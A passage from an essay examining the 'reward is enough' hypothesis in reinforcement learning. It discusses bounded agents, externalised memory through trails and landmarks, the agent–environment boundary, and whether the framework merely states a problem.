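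*K* is not computable in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues train agents on a substitute. The agent's score is the difference between the errors of a predictor that stops learning now and those of one that continues. They prove that an agent maximising this score is suboptimal if it stops learning. This is almost true by definition, since the two predictors are identical if neither learns, and the score is then zero. The theorem doesn't show that an agent which maximises pebbles or satiation has to keep learning. Showing that would require an argument like the one about the two woods, which depends on a particular limit and a particular kind of change.

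A small agent may also need to know less than we would expect from the size of its world. Baltieri and colleagues give the example of a hidden coin. The agent can toss the coin again or leave it alone, and after each action it gets a reading of the coin that is sometimes wrong. If 10% of readings are wrong, one reading of "heads" after a toss makes heads 90% likely, a second makes it 98.8% likely, and a third 99.9%. To predict the readings for every possible series of actions, an agent needs infinitely many degrees of belief. But the agent in the example never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, so it gets at most three readings per toss, and only seven degrees of belief ever occur. The knowledge needed to predict what will actually happen therefore depends on the agent's behaviour as well as on the environment. The example has no reward, so it doesn't show whether an agent would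 get more reward by avoiding complicated situations.

### Footprints as memory

The position of the boundary between agent and environment also affects which abilities an agent needs. Martin and colleagues define artifacts as observations that guarantee something about the past. They say that an agent externalises memory if it would need more capacity to do equally well in a copy of the environment without artifacts. The visible path in their first grid experiment also showed agents the way, so the researchers tested less helpful marks. With a randomly drawn path or a few geometric landmarks, agents with 256 weights per action did at least as well as agents with 400 weights per action and no marks.

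A landmark shows a traveller where they are but doesn't record where they have been, so calling it memory seems odd. By this definition, almost anything in the surroundings that makes a task easier for a small agent could count. The last experiment is closer to what people mean by memory. Each agent left a trail that gradually faded, and an agent with 256 weights did at least as well as a larger agent without a trail. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for leaving or reading the trail. But they couldn't avoid leaving one, so the experiment doesn't show that reward teaches agents to record information.

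Martin concludes in the programme of UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium* that, at least for memory, the boundary between agent and environment is "more porous than typically assumed". The formalism needs a boundary, but a theorist can often choose where to put it. If a squirrel scratches a mark on each tree it has emptied, the squirrel and the trees together have a memory, though the squirrel itself needs only to make and read marks. Silver and colleagues count the body as part of the environment, so on their definition even a full stomach is an external record of having eaten. Similarly, writing out and rereading a page of working is part of someone's thinking if the page is part of the agent, and a series of actions and observations if the page is part of the environment.

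Whether high reward *requires* an ability therefore depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. For example, whether a squirrel in the snow needs its own memory to avoid searching the same place twice depends on whether the snow keeps its tracks and on what else counts as part of the agent.

### Is the framework only a statement of the problem?

Silver and colleagues could answer that none of this was their subject. They treat the environment as the problem and the agent as whatever solves it. In a footnote they compare the term "reinforcement learning" to "mountain climbing", which can mean the problem of getting up a peak or the methods for doing so, such as ropes and pitons. A description of the problem isn't faulty for leaving out the methods, and Sutton's distinction between the problem and the solution fits this defence.

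The defence works for abilities defined by behaviour. The T-maze explains why every successful agent's choice at the junction depends on the cue, just as a cliff explains why every successful climber has some way of holding on. The 2021 paper mostly describes its claim as being about behaviour that "exhibits" abilities.

But the squirrel's list includes planning, and Silver and colleagues invite readers to extend their account to imagination, attention and reasoning. People usually use these words for something that happens inside the agent. If "planning" means only acting as a planner would, the table counts as planning too, and the hypothesis no longer explains the ability people usually mean. If it means searching through possible futures, the problem doesn't require planning, because the table solves it equally well without searching.

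The paper's definition of knowledge raises the same difficulty. Silver and colleagues define it as "information that is internal to the agent", such as the parameters of the functions with which it chooses actions. A bare function from histories to actions has no parameters, only inputs and outputs. One could replace this definition with a behavioural one, as Richens and colleagues do for world models, but then an agent could have knowledge without using it to work anything out.

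Silver and colleagues also rely on the agent's limits to explain learning. They argue that an animal has to learn because it can't store all the knowledge it might need. Yet their definition of an instance of the reinforcement learning problem lists the environment, the reward signal and the form of the total to maximise, but omits the bounded set from which the agent comes.

The problem could easily include the set of allowed agents. "Find the best agent for this environment and this reward" would become "find the best agent that fits into this much memory and answers this quickly". This would preserve much of the claim that reward maximisation explains abilities, because one could then prove that, in a particular set, only agents that search a map do well. But the choice of set would then be part of the explanation. A squirrel with room for 200 entries in memory has to plan its routes between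 the 30 trees, while one with room for 1,000 can look them up, although both are equally hungry and live in the same wood.
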